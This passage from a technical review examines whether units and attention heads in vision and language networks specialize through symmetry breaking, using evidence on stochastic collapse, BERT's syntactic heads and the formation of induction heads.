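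There is better evidence for the third sign, at least early in training. Roles separate during the steepest part of learning, as the theory predicts. Later changes are harder to reconcile with the theory, because class selectivity in modules 4 to 6 grows and then shrinks, whereas units in Saad and Solla's model keep the roles they acquire.

The most likely explanation is that classes are the wrong roles to measure in these layers. If a unit first responds to one breed of dog and later to fur in general, its index drops, even though its new role may be just as specific and more useful. The fall would then reflect a change of roles, which the standard theory cannot describe because its teacher has only one layer of hidden units. Scoring the same channels for both classes and simpler concepts at every checkpoint could confirm this. Without that test, the fall could equally mean that units became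 less specialized.

A falling module average in ResNet-50 could also hide opposite trends, with a minority of channels becoming more selective. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, separated units that have a close counterpart in another, independently trained model from those that don't. In larger OpenCLIP models, the units with counterparts more often responded to a single recognizable feature, and the rest did so less often. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a unit responded to a single feature, based on the images that activated it most. Dravid and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, and they leave open how the shared units emerge during training.

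### Many units for one class

The index can be high and stay high even if units don't specialize in different classes. If every channel in a layer responded only to zebras, the average index would be 1 and the layer would be almost entirely redundant. Layers in module 7 have up to 2,048 channels for 1,000 classes, so some channels there must share a preferred class.

In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) measured how much classes share units in a small transformer with a convolutional first layer, trained on 100 classes of image. They trained a new output layer on each block, then silenced all but one of its inputs to see which classes the remaining unit could signal by itself. The classes still overlapped heavily after training, with each of the 256 units in the last block signalling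 about 15 classes on average and each class having about 37 units.

Attention heads divided the classes more clearly than single units did. Koresh and colleagues assigned a class to a head if it appeared at least twice as often among that head's units as among those of any other head. In the last block, they could assign 74 of the 100 classes to one of the four heads, with 23, 15, 15 and 21 classes per head. In the block before it, they could assign only 39. Related classes tended to belong to the same head. On a task with ten classes, no head dominated any class.

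The division of classes among heads has been described as spontaneous symmetry breaking, the physicists' term for what happens when the theory's units leave the plateau. The trained network does have the kind of division that such an event would produce. But the comparison is between blocks of one trained network, so it doesn't show how the heads changed during training. We would require checkpoints to find out whether the heads ever shared the classes equally, and whether the loss dropped when they stopped.

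A simple check for redundancy among ResNet-50's channels needs only the class averages used to compute the index. At each checkpoint, one can count how many different classes have the highest average activation in at least one channel. If each channel's top class were random, 2,048 channels would cover about 871 of the 1,000 classes, and 256 channels would cover about 226. A count far below these numbers during the early burst would mean that many channels had learned the same few classes, which is close to the redundancy the theory predicts before specialization. A count near or above them would mean that the channels had spread out over the classes from the start.

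## Do units in vision networks grow more distinct or more alike?

Class selectivity describes what a unit responds to, but not whether another unit responds to the same thing. In the theory, units become distinct as they leave the plateau. A separate line of research predicts that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can instead pull different units together until they are copies. Chen and colleagues, who call this stochastic collapse, found large groups of near-copies in trained image classifiers.

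### Invariant sets

An invariant set is a collection of weight settings that SGD can't leave once it has entered, whatever the learning rate, the batch size or the order of the examples. Chen and colleagues study two kinds. In the first, two units of a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, so every example changes both in the same way. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and each pair has its own set. In the second, all of a unit's weights are zero. With most modern activation functions, such a unit gets no updates.

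Randomly initialized units don't start in these sets. What matters is whether training draws nearby weights closer to a set or pushes them away.

### How noise can pull two units together

Let θ be the difference between two units' weights, measured along one direction. Swapping the units turns θ into −θ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has zero slope at θ = 0, which is usually either a minimum or a maximum along that direction. If it is a maximum, gradient descent on the full data set drives the units apart. In the theory, this instability ends the plateau.

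SGD computes each step from a small batch, and the curvature of the loss varies between batches. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) shows that when the difference θ between two units is near 0, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature for that batch. Suppose η is 0.1, and h is −6 for half of the batches and 5 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so θ = 0 is a local maximum of the loss, and full-batch training multiplies θ by 1.05 at every step. SGD multiplies it by either 1.6 or 0.5, and one step of each gives 0.8. After 100 steps, full-batch training has increased θ to 131 times its original size, while a typical SGD run has shrunk it to about 1/70,000 of its original size.

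In this example, the units merge at learning rates between 0.033 and 0.275. Below that range the noise is too weak to merge them, and above it the steps overshoot. Chen and colleagues saw a similar upper limit when they trained a two-unit network with random errors added to the labels. Raising the learning rate sped up the merging until a threshold, above which the units no longer merged.

They work out the condition for merging in continuous time, using a loss with two valleys:

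L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)².

The minima lie at θ = ±√μ, with a hilltop between them at zero. One can think of the two valleys as the two ways of dividing two roles between two units. Near the hilltop, θ grows at the rate μ, which plays the part of 1/τ in the escape formula. The noise has strength ζθ, so it vanishes when the units are identical. The logarithm of θ then drifts at the rate

μ − ζ²/2,

and θ collapses to zero when μ is at most ζ²/2. In general, a hilltop attracts if its downward curvature is less than ζ²/2. Since ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, doubling the learning rate doubles the steepness that the noise can overcome.

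Chen and colleagues simulated this loss with μ = 1.5, for which the threshold is ζ = 1.73. At ζ = 0.1, the runs stayed near the minima at ±1.22. At ζ = 1, they spread out toward zero, and their theoretical long-run distribution peaks at ±0.71. At ζ = 2.5, they collapsed to zero, where the loss is highest between the two minima.

The result changes when two units can differ in more than one direction. If noise of equal strength acts in k directions, the drift becomes μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2, so with three or more directions the noise pushes the units apart. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, likewise conclude that evenly spread noise can't hold units together in high dimensions without help from the loss or from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. This agrees with Saad and Solla's run, in which training noise kept the units from becoming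 identical on the plateau. Units in a real layer have hundreds or thousands of weights, so gradient noise can merge them by itself only if it is concentrated in a few directions.

The noise must also vanish when the units are identical. Noise from rounding errors and dropout does not vanish in that case, which is why ConstNet's units could separate.

### Clusters in trained classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps. They also trained ResNet-18 for a million steps on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The VGG-16 had no dropout that could have separated copies of a unit.

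Several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly the same incoming weights. The same clusters appeared in the outgoing weights when the units were kept in the same order, so the units in a cluster receive and pass on almost the same information. The pictures of these clusters group units within a normalized distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.95 for vectors of equal length. The counts are described as using the stricter 10 percent rule from the section on measurement. Unrelated units with so many weights would almost never meet either standard.

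In some other layers, the distances between units quickly settled around 2, the value for unrelated vectors. In others, the distances developed a second peak near 0 during training. Neither pattern matches the rise and fall in similarity that the theory predicts for narrow networks, though a brief early rise could have gone unnoticed.

Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent units dropped most where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that many of the extra channels were surplus. The count excludes both duplicates and units whose weights had almost vanished, so a lower count does not always mean that more units merged.

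Longer training had the same effect. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent units kept falling between 10,000 and 40,000 steps. Units became more alike during this plateau, whereas the theory's plateau ends when units become distinct. When Chen and colleagues then cut the learning rate to 0.01, the networks that had trained longer at the high rate reached higher test accuracy.

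### Noise or weight decay?

All of these runs also used weight decay of 0.0005, which can merge units even without noise. Ziyin proves that for any two different units, replacing both with their average lowers the regularized loss if weight decay is strong enough. The replacement reduces the sum of squared weights by half the squared distance between the units. If the unregularized loss hardly depends on the difference between them, even weak decay is enough.

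In Chen and colleagues' runs, this pull should shrink a difference that does not affect the loss by a factor of 2.7 every 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, or every 20,000 steps at 0.01. This estimate accounts for their momentum of 0.9, which makes each gradient count about ten times. Weight decay should therefore cause more merging at high learning rates and over longer training, as gradient noise should. Two other experiments are better for distinguishing the two explanations.

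| Change in training | Independent units | Gradient noise predicts | Weight decay predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| More steps at a high rate | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| More random errors in the labels | Fewer | Fewer | No direct effect |
| Smaller batches | No simple pattern | Fewer | No direct effect |

The label experiment supports the noise explanation, although wrong labels also weaken the signal that keeps units apart, which would make decay more effective. The batch-size result is harder to explain by noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that their image sampling and random changes to the images complicated the effect.

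Ziyin varied weight decay in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, keeping the learning rate at 0.1 and the batch size at 128, and measured correlations among 128 units near the output on 2,000 new images. With weight decay of 0.001, the units formed blocks with strongly correlated activity. Without weight decay, these blocks were very rare, so the noise at this common learning rate and batch size was not enough to produce them. However, correlated units need not have the same weights. With 128 units and only ten classes, a block might consist of units that have all specialized in the same class.

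*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a related kind of redundancy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where some groups of units are "clones", meaning that each group captures all the relevant features by itself. Clones appeared only in networks that used weight decay and fitted their training images almost perfectly. Most networks trained on ImageNet don't fit their training images that closely, and measurements on ImageNet did not show the growing redundancy seen on the smaller data sets. Merging may therefore be uncommon in networks where all the units are still needed.

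### Units that vanish

Surplus units can also disappear. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained about 500,000 networks to see which invariant sets they end in. Their main example was a 12-layer VGG network with only 12,036 weights and an S-shaped activation function. It learned to classify MNIST digits with half of the training labels wrong, which made the task harder and sped up its collapse into an invariant set.

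After 30 passes through the data, several units in the last hidden layer typically had almost no weight left. Across a grid of starting points, the networks ended with 1,772 different combinations of vanished units, yet average test accuracy was 97.6 percent, excluding networks that collapsed completely. Ly and Gong identified each outcome by which units had vanished. They didn't compare every pair of units within each layer, which would have been needed to find merged units, so the experiment doesn't rule out merging.

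The outcome was very sensitive to the initial weights. When Ly and Gong changed one weight at a time by the smallest amount the computer can represent, 47.7 percent of the resulting pairs of networks ended with different combinations. This fits the theory's fourth sign, that small initial differences determine what becomes of each unit.

They also studied a network with two units and eight training examples, where the outcomes are easier to identify. From most starting points, the two units ended up either identical or with exactly opposite weights. At the high learning rate of 2.7, the weights moved chaotically, but the units still merged. Training used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, so random batches are not essential for merging in small networks.

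### Learning rate and timing

The learning rate η also limits merging more generally. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, prove that one training step multiplies the distance between two units by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK. For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss. If η is below 1/K, the lower bound is positive, so different units can never become exactly identical, but they can if η is above 1/K.

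Full-batch training often increases the curvature until it reaches about 2/η, twice the value at which merging becomes possible. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that networks first learn the task and later simplify. But their theorem concerns exact merging and does not rule out near-copies at low learning rates. At half the critical rate, the distance between two units could still halve at every step, falling below 10 percent of its original value after four steps.

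*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes a network with 200 ReLU units trained on four points. The network fitted the data within 447 epochs, while its units still pointed in widely scattered directions. Over tens of thousands of further epochs, weight decay drew the units into groups that each shared a direction. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) calls any such grouping "condensation" and notes that ReLU units with the same direction can act as a single unit.

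Evidence from larger networks is indirect. Ramachandran and Sra saw whole groups of units merge suddenly in toy models, but in image classifiers they tracked the effective rank of the weights, which can fall for reasons other than merging. They also tested pairs of units in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where the condition for units to hold together was met at 50 to 62 percent of checkpoints. They leave tests on large models to future work.

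### Does merging contradict the theory?

Merging would contradict the theory if it joined units that the task needs to keep separate. In the two-unit example from the first section, if a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights is added to the error, the merged state has the lower total only when γ is above roughly 0.01. Weight decay of 0.0005 usually corresponds to γ = 0.00025, about 40 times less. The comparison is rough because image classifiers use a different loss, but it suggests that ordinary weight decay merges spare units and is much too weak to merge necessary ones.

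The theory allows for spare units. In Saad and Solla's model they shrink to zero, like the units in Ly and Gong's VGG network. They become lasting duplicates in Richert and colleagues' version, much like the units in one of Chen and colleagues' clusters. Units can thus become more alike within a group while the groups remain distinct. The usual calculations assume a low learning rate, fresh examples and no weight decay, whereas the image classifiers trained on the same photographs many times at high learning rates.

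Strong noise may still remove useful roles if they are weak. Chen and colleagues show this in a linear teacher-student model, where the student learns each part of the teacher's function separately. At a high learning rate, the student never learns the parts whose signal is weaker than the noise threshold. Lowering the rate makes some of them learnable, but the student takes longer to learn them if the high rate has pushed its weights closer to zero. The escape formula predicts the same kind of delay.

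Merged units in an image classifier might separate in the same way when the learning rate drops. Chen and colleagues counted independent units only before the drop, so their results don't show whether this happened. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) finds that the time SGD needs to separate nearly identical units depends on how often it samples inputs that distinguish them, so separation could be slow if such inputs are rare.

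Measuring role scores before and after units merge would test the theory more directly. If the units in each cluster already had the same role, merging would only remove duplicates, which is consistent with the theory. If units with clearly different roles merged while the loss stayed flat, the theory would be wrong about what happens after specialization.

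## Do syntactic attention heads appear when the loss drops?

BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, has a clear moment when units take on roles as the loss falls, which none of the image classifiers had. Early in training its loss falls steeply, and at the same time some of its attention heads begin to link words that are grammatically related, such as determiners to nouns or objects to verbs. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this pattern syntactic attention structure. (This is Angelica Chen, not the Chen who studied stochastic collapse.) The timing fits the theory's third sign, but it doesn't show that the heads were ever alike.

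### Scoring heads on grammar

BERT is trained by masked language modelling, in which about 15 percent of the tokens in a text are hidden and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each hidden token. A loss of 1.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 17 percent.

This task does not explicitly involve grammar. Researchers look for grammar in the model using dependency parses, which give every word except the main verb one parent, the word it depends on. In "The old dog chased a cat", the parent of "old" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "chased".

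*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each attention head as a simple parser. For each word, it took the other word the head attends to most as the predicted parent. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words matched to the correct parent, regardless of the grammatical relation between them.

The table applies this to three invented heads, with correct guesses in bold. Head A always attends to the next word. Head B links determiners to their nouns, head C links objects to their verbs, and both otherwise attend to the full stop.

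| Word | Parent | Relation | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner | old | **dog** | full stop |
| old | dog | adjective | **dog** | full stop | full stop |
| dog | chased | subject | **chased** | full stop | full stop |
| a | cat | determiner | **cat** | **cat** | full stop |
| cat | chased | object | full stop | full stop | **chased** |

The best single head is A, with three out of five, or 60 percent. Chen and colleagues instead choose the best head for each relation and pool the results. That means B for determiners, A for adjectives and subjects, and C for objects, which gives 100 percent. They also count attention in either direction, from child to parent or parent to child.

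Head A scores well without using any grammar, so the score needs a baseline. In the fully trained BERT, Clark and colleagues found that the best single head scored 34.5 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Heads did much better on some relations. One head matched determiners to their nouns 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the best fixed distance. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 percent and the best fixed distance scored 70.2 percent. Some of a model's pooled score can therefore come from heads that only track position.

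### The jump during training

Chen and colleagues trained the standard BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They used three random seeds, and they analysed only the first 300,000 steps because longer runs often became unstable. They computed the attachment score on 1,000 parsed *Wall Street Journal* documents. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50 percent.

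In all three runs, the attachment score jumped over a short period and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues date the jump to the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, which they call the structure onset. The onset coincided with the start of a steep fall in the loss that spanned 20,000–30,000 steps. The loss kept falling after the attachment score had levelled off, and during that time the BLiMP accuracy curve also bent upward.

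Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a similar order in models that read only from left to right. In the public Pythia checkpoints, the attachment score rose abruptly at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterward. The order was less clear in small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves, where some grammatical ability evidently came before the syntactic heads. BLiMP accuracy in these models was already climbing at 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million, around the time the attachment score jumped, and then climbed again.

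UAS counts each guess only as right or wrong, so its jump could be an artifact. To check, Chen and colleagues also plotted the average attention on the correct word, which jumped too. Softmax could still have made a gradual change in the heads look sudden.

They also tracked the intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations, an estimate of how many directions the representations vary in across texts. It declined for most of training but rose between the structure onset and the increase in BLiMP accuracy. Because it measures variation across texts, not across heads, its rise is not evidence that the heads were becoming more distinct.

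### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

Timing alone can't show that the model needs these heads. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. So they intervened during training, by minimizing

masked-word loss + λ × (syntactic attention).

For each parent and child in a parse, the second term adds together the highest attention weight in each direction across all heads and layers, then sums over all pairs. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. An automatic parser produced the parses.

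The table shows results after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The loss excludes the added term. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which researchers briefly train the finished model.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74%, then 75% | 0.74, then 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67%, then 62% | 0.69, then 0.73 |
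| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74%, then 77% | 0.59, then 0.63 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75%, then 76% | 0.74, then 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the jump in the attachment score and left the model worse at predicting words. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model was still 17 points above guessing on BLiMP, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. With three seeds, the gap between them is just under two standard errors, so it is much less certain than the difference in loss. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore somewhat too strong.

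Aoyama and Wilcox repeated the suppression in two-layer GPT-2 models. The stronger penalty kept the attachment score near zero, and BLiMP accuracy fell as the penalty increased. This supports a causal link, although the penalty may affect more than grammar. A word's syntactic parent is often right next to it, so the penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general. A useful control would penalize attention between equally close words that have no grammatical link.

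Promoting syntactic attention helped at first but later worsened the loss more than suppressing it did. The size of the reward may explain this. A text of 512 tokens has perhaps 400 parent-child pairs, each of which can contribute at most 2 to the added term. If λ was −0.001, the same size as in the suppression runs, the reward could reach about 0.8, enough for training to favor it at the expense of word prediction. BLiMP accuracy hardly changed, so strengthening these attention patterns beyond their natural level improved grammatical ability little, if at all.

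### The competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss still dropped suddenly, at around 6,000 steps. This was earlier than in the ordinary model, and for a while the suppressed model outperformed the other two. Its loss then declined much more gradually. A sudden drop therefore doesn't require syntactic heads, which makes the loss curve weaker evidence that a model has them.

Chen and colleagues infer that the suppressed model had found another strategy that relied on the general content of a long passage rather than the grammar of nearby words. To test this, they gave both models short segments of different lengths, each with one token hidden. The suppressed model improved first on the longest segments and later on shorter ones. The ordinary model seemed to improve on all lengths at once, but its checkpoints at that stage may have been too far apart to show an order. The suppressed model's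 attention also varied less predictably with distance, though it still concentrated on a few tokens.

If the two strategies compete, briefly suppressing the grammatical one might help the model learn the other. Chen and colleagues tried lifting the penalty at different steps, and lifting it after 3,000 steps worked best. The attachment score then jumped earlier and further than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was only 0.02 lower. They had picked this setting because it had the lowest loss, and the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

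Longer suppression delayed the jump and made it smaller, until there was no clear jump left. Lifting the penalty during the alternative strategy's own drop in loss led to worse loss, BLiMP accuracy and GLUE scores than lifting it before or after. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all the models 50,000 steps after lifting the penalty, so differences in how long each had trained without it don't fully explain the result.

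In BERT, two different solutions competed early in training, and the outcome affected whether the syntactic heads appeared at all. Saad and Solla's model has no such competition, because all its specialized arrangements are equally good.

### Did the heads divide up the roles?

The attachment score can't show whether a symmetry between BERT's heads broke, because it keeps only the best head's score for each relation. Suppose a layer has four heads, and each scores 20 percent on each of four equally common relations. The pooled score could rise to 80 percent in at least three ways. The last column averages the gap between a head's best score and its other scores.

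| What the heads learn | Pooled score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One head learns all four relations | 80% | 0 |
| Every head learns all four relations | 80% | 0 |
| Each head learns a different relation | 80% | 60 points |

The heads divide up the roles only in the last case. In the second, they are fully redundant, but the attachment score is the same. The term Chen and colleagues add in training has the same limitation, since it also uses only the highest attention weight across all heads. Their experiments test whether the model needs some head to attend to grammar, not whether it needs different heads for different relations.

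The trained BERT is closest to the last row. Clark and colleagues list the best head for each of 14 relations. Nine different heads appear in the list, and no single head does well at many relations. However, the nine heads are spread over five layers, and only heads in the same layer are interchangeable. Layer 8 is the best place to test the theory because four of its heads are each the best at a different relation (determiners, direct objects, subjects, and clauses that serve as objects).

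That leaves open how those four heads developed before the loss dropped. They may have become alike and then separated, as the theory predicts for narrow networks. Or they may have started out different because of their random weights, and acquired their roles without ever being similar.

Scoring every head on every relation and measuring the similarity between the attention patterns of every pair of heads in a layer, on the same checkpoints, would settle this. Researchers already have to compute the scores to find the best heads. If the theory is right, the gap should stay at its untrained level until just before the loss drops. A peak in similarity during this period would be strong evidence that the heads had converged. If the heads already have clearly different roles by then, the drop has some other cause. The public BERT checkpoints are too far apart to test this, so someone would have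 to retrain the model and save it every few hundred steps.

Nobody appears to have made both measurements across this drop, but several groups have made part of them. Clark and colleagues compared all pairs of heads in the trained BERT and found that heads in the same layer often had similar attention patterns. This may be partly because more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a token that marks the end of a text, which acts as an attention sink. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports that heads in the same layer became increasingly aligned across checkpoints of OLMo-2, a more recent model. If BERT's heads behave the same way, their similarity could rise over training even as their roles separate.

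Aoyama and Wilcox computed an attachment score for each head at five checkpoints around the jump. They used these scores only to test whether removing syntactic heads made a model's predictions match human reading times better, and did not report how the roles were distributed. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked attention to the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical. The largest changes were in a few heads, which differed from one grammatical phenomenon to another. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) followed individual heads in a 24-layer Pythia model. It compared their weights with features that the earliest gradients should produce, and found that heads in layer 13 came to differ from one another faster than those in layers 2 and 24. These two results suggest that heads take on different roles, but neither study tested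 whether the heads were redundant beforehand.

Choosing the best head separately at each checkpoint can also hide a role that passes from one head to another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. In ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model, median accuracy had reached 96.9 percent by step 2,000 and was 91.7 percent at the final step, 143,000. None of the ten had the same three most important heads at both steps. In a model with a billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 were the most important early on, but a head in layer 13 had overtaken them by step 18,000. A best-head score would have shown almost no change here, and so would have hidden this difference from the theory, in which units keep their roles once they have them.

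Yao and colleagues found these heads by changing their activity and observing the effect on the verb, which is a stricter test than looking at attention. The stricter test matters because, in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), disrupting heads with syntactic attention patterns affected grammatical predictions more than disrupting random heads did on only one of two measures. A head can therefore attend to the right word while other parts of the network supply much of the same information.

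## Do induction heads arise by heads dividing up roles?

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model repeat patterns from earlier in the same text. Like BERT's syntactic heads, they appear suddenly as the loss falls. Very small models also form them, so researchers can retrain those models with heads switched off or parts of the computation supplied in advance. These experiments suggest that induction heads appear suddenly because several parts of the computation have to work together before any is useful. Interchangeable heads do divide up some of the work, but the suddenness doesn't depend on it.

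### How an induction head works

An induction head completes patterns of the form A B … A with B. For example, after the text "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", it predicts "Dursley". Two heads in different layers work together to make this prediction.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing |
| 2 | Dursley | "comes after Mrs" |
| 3 | was | "comes after Dursley" |
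| 4 | thin | "comes after was" |
| 5 | full stop | "comes after thin" |
| 6 | Mrs | "comes after a full stop" |

The previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that token, as the last column shows. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the final "Mrs" to the token that came after an earlier "Mrs", which is "Dursley", and makes that word more likely. The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it also works on sequences that weren't in the training data.

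*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. One common version gives the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and averages this attention over the tokens in the second copy. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. The tokens are random so that memorized phrases don't help. However, a head that always attends 49 positions back would also score 1, and repeating the test with sequences of other lengths helps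 rule this out.

### The jump in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

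Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. They got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

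Models with one layer had no bump, formed no induction heads and learned little from context. In an ordinary one-layer model, a head can't search for "the token after Mrs", because the key it compares with describes only the token itself and its position. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix in the key of the previous token:

new key = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

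where k_j is the key of token j and each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models and began earlier in deeper ones.

Large models had only 15 checkpoints each, so the exact order of events in their training is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues also point out that the jump may mark when a model learns to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result.

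### Symmetry breaking or assembly?

The theory of specialization suggests that all the heads in a layer do much the same thing during the plateau, and that the jump comes when small differences between them grow and one head takes on the induction role. Another possible explanation is that the circuit needs two parts that depend on each other. A previous-token head is of little use without an induction head to read its output, and an induction head has nothing to match against without a previous-token head. Each would receive only a weak training signal until the other was partly in place, even if each layer had only one head.

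The two heads in an induction circuit are in different layers, so their different roles can't come from a broken permutation symmetry. The question is whether heads within a layer have to divide up roles before the loss can drop.

Mixing in the previous token's key makes the jump come earlier. This supports the assembly explanation, because the mixing supplies one of the parts to be assembled. Symmetry breaking doesn't obviously explain the earlier jump, since the heads remain as interchangeable as before.

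Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no feedforward layers. Each input showed images of two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorizing them did not help. Accuracy stalled at 50 percent, with the model guessing between the two labels it had just seen, and then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent.

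#### Several heads take the same role

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest, Head 3, reached 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off. Those seven together also reached about 98 percent without Head 3. Switching off any other single head made almost no difference.

This redundancy rules out the idea that only one head ends up with the role. It doesn't rule out symmetry breaking in general, because the second layer has only one main function in this task, and surplus units can remain duplicates in the theory too.

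Some results hinted at a finer division of roles, by label. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and two weaker heads made almost no mistakes on those labels. But the other heads tended to do worse than usual on the inputs that Head 3 got wrong, so they were not generally compensating for it. Singh and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

The heads in the first layer did divide up roles. Three attended to the previous token, and the other five mainly supplied information for copying the label. Singh and colleagues showed this by removing each group's influence on either where the second layer attended or what it copied.

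| First-layer heads | Accuracy without their influence on matching | Accuracy without their influence on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 69.87% | 99.85% |
| Other five heads | 99.32% | 34.27% |

These heads were interchangeable before training, so this is the kind of division the theory describes. But the measurements come from the finished network, so they don't show whether the heads were alike on the plateau.

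#### The drop remains when no equal heads are left

Singh and colleagues then retrained the network with only one head active in the second layer. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, and the loss still plateaued before dropping suddenly, though the drop came later than with all heads active. Extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for the sudden drop.

The first layer still had eight heads, which could have broken a symmetry among themselves. Singh and colleagues isolated the parts of the circuit with a method they call clamping, which fixes part of the computation at its correct result throughout training so that the network has to learn only the rest. The table shows the results with one active head in the second layer.

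| Parts supplied | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Previous-token step, matching, copying | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step | Matching, copying | Sudden drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
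| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The second row is the strongest evidence against symmetry breaking as the cause. The first layer's work is already done and the second layer has one head, so no interchangeable heads remain, yet the loss still drops suddenly. The row also shows that assembly happens within a head as well as between layers, since matching and copying take place in the same head and depend on each other.

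A small calculation shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc)·bc,

and b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, each initially grows at a rate of only 0.0001, because the other two are so weak. They take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. With one part supplied, the other two need about 4 units. With two supplied, the last part needs 0.7 and has no plateau. Singh and colleagues use vectors in place of single numbers, but their model stalls for the same reason.

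If learning each part depends on the others, slowing any one of them should delay the whole circuit. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and using more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network.

The two layers also have to match each other. Singh and colleagues gave an untrained second layer the trained first layer from another run. The second layer learned much faster if both runs had started from the same initial weights. A trained first layer is evidently not enough, because the second layer has to learn to read the particular directions the first one writes in.

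### When the initial weights choose the circuit

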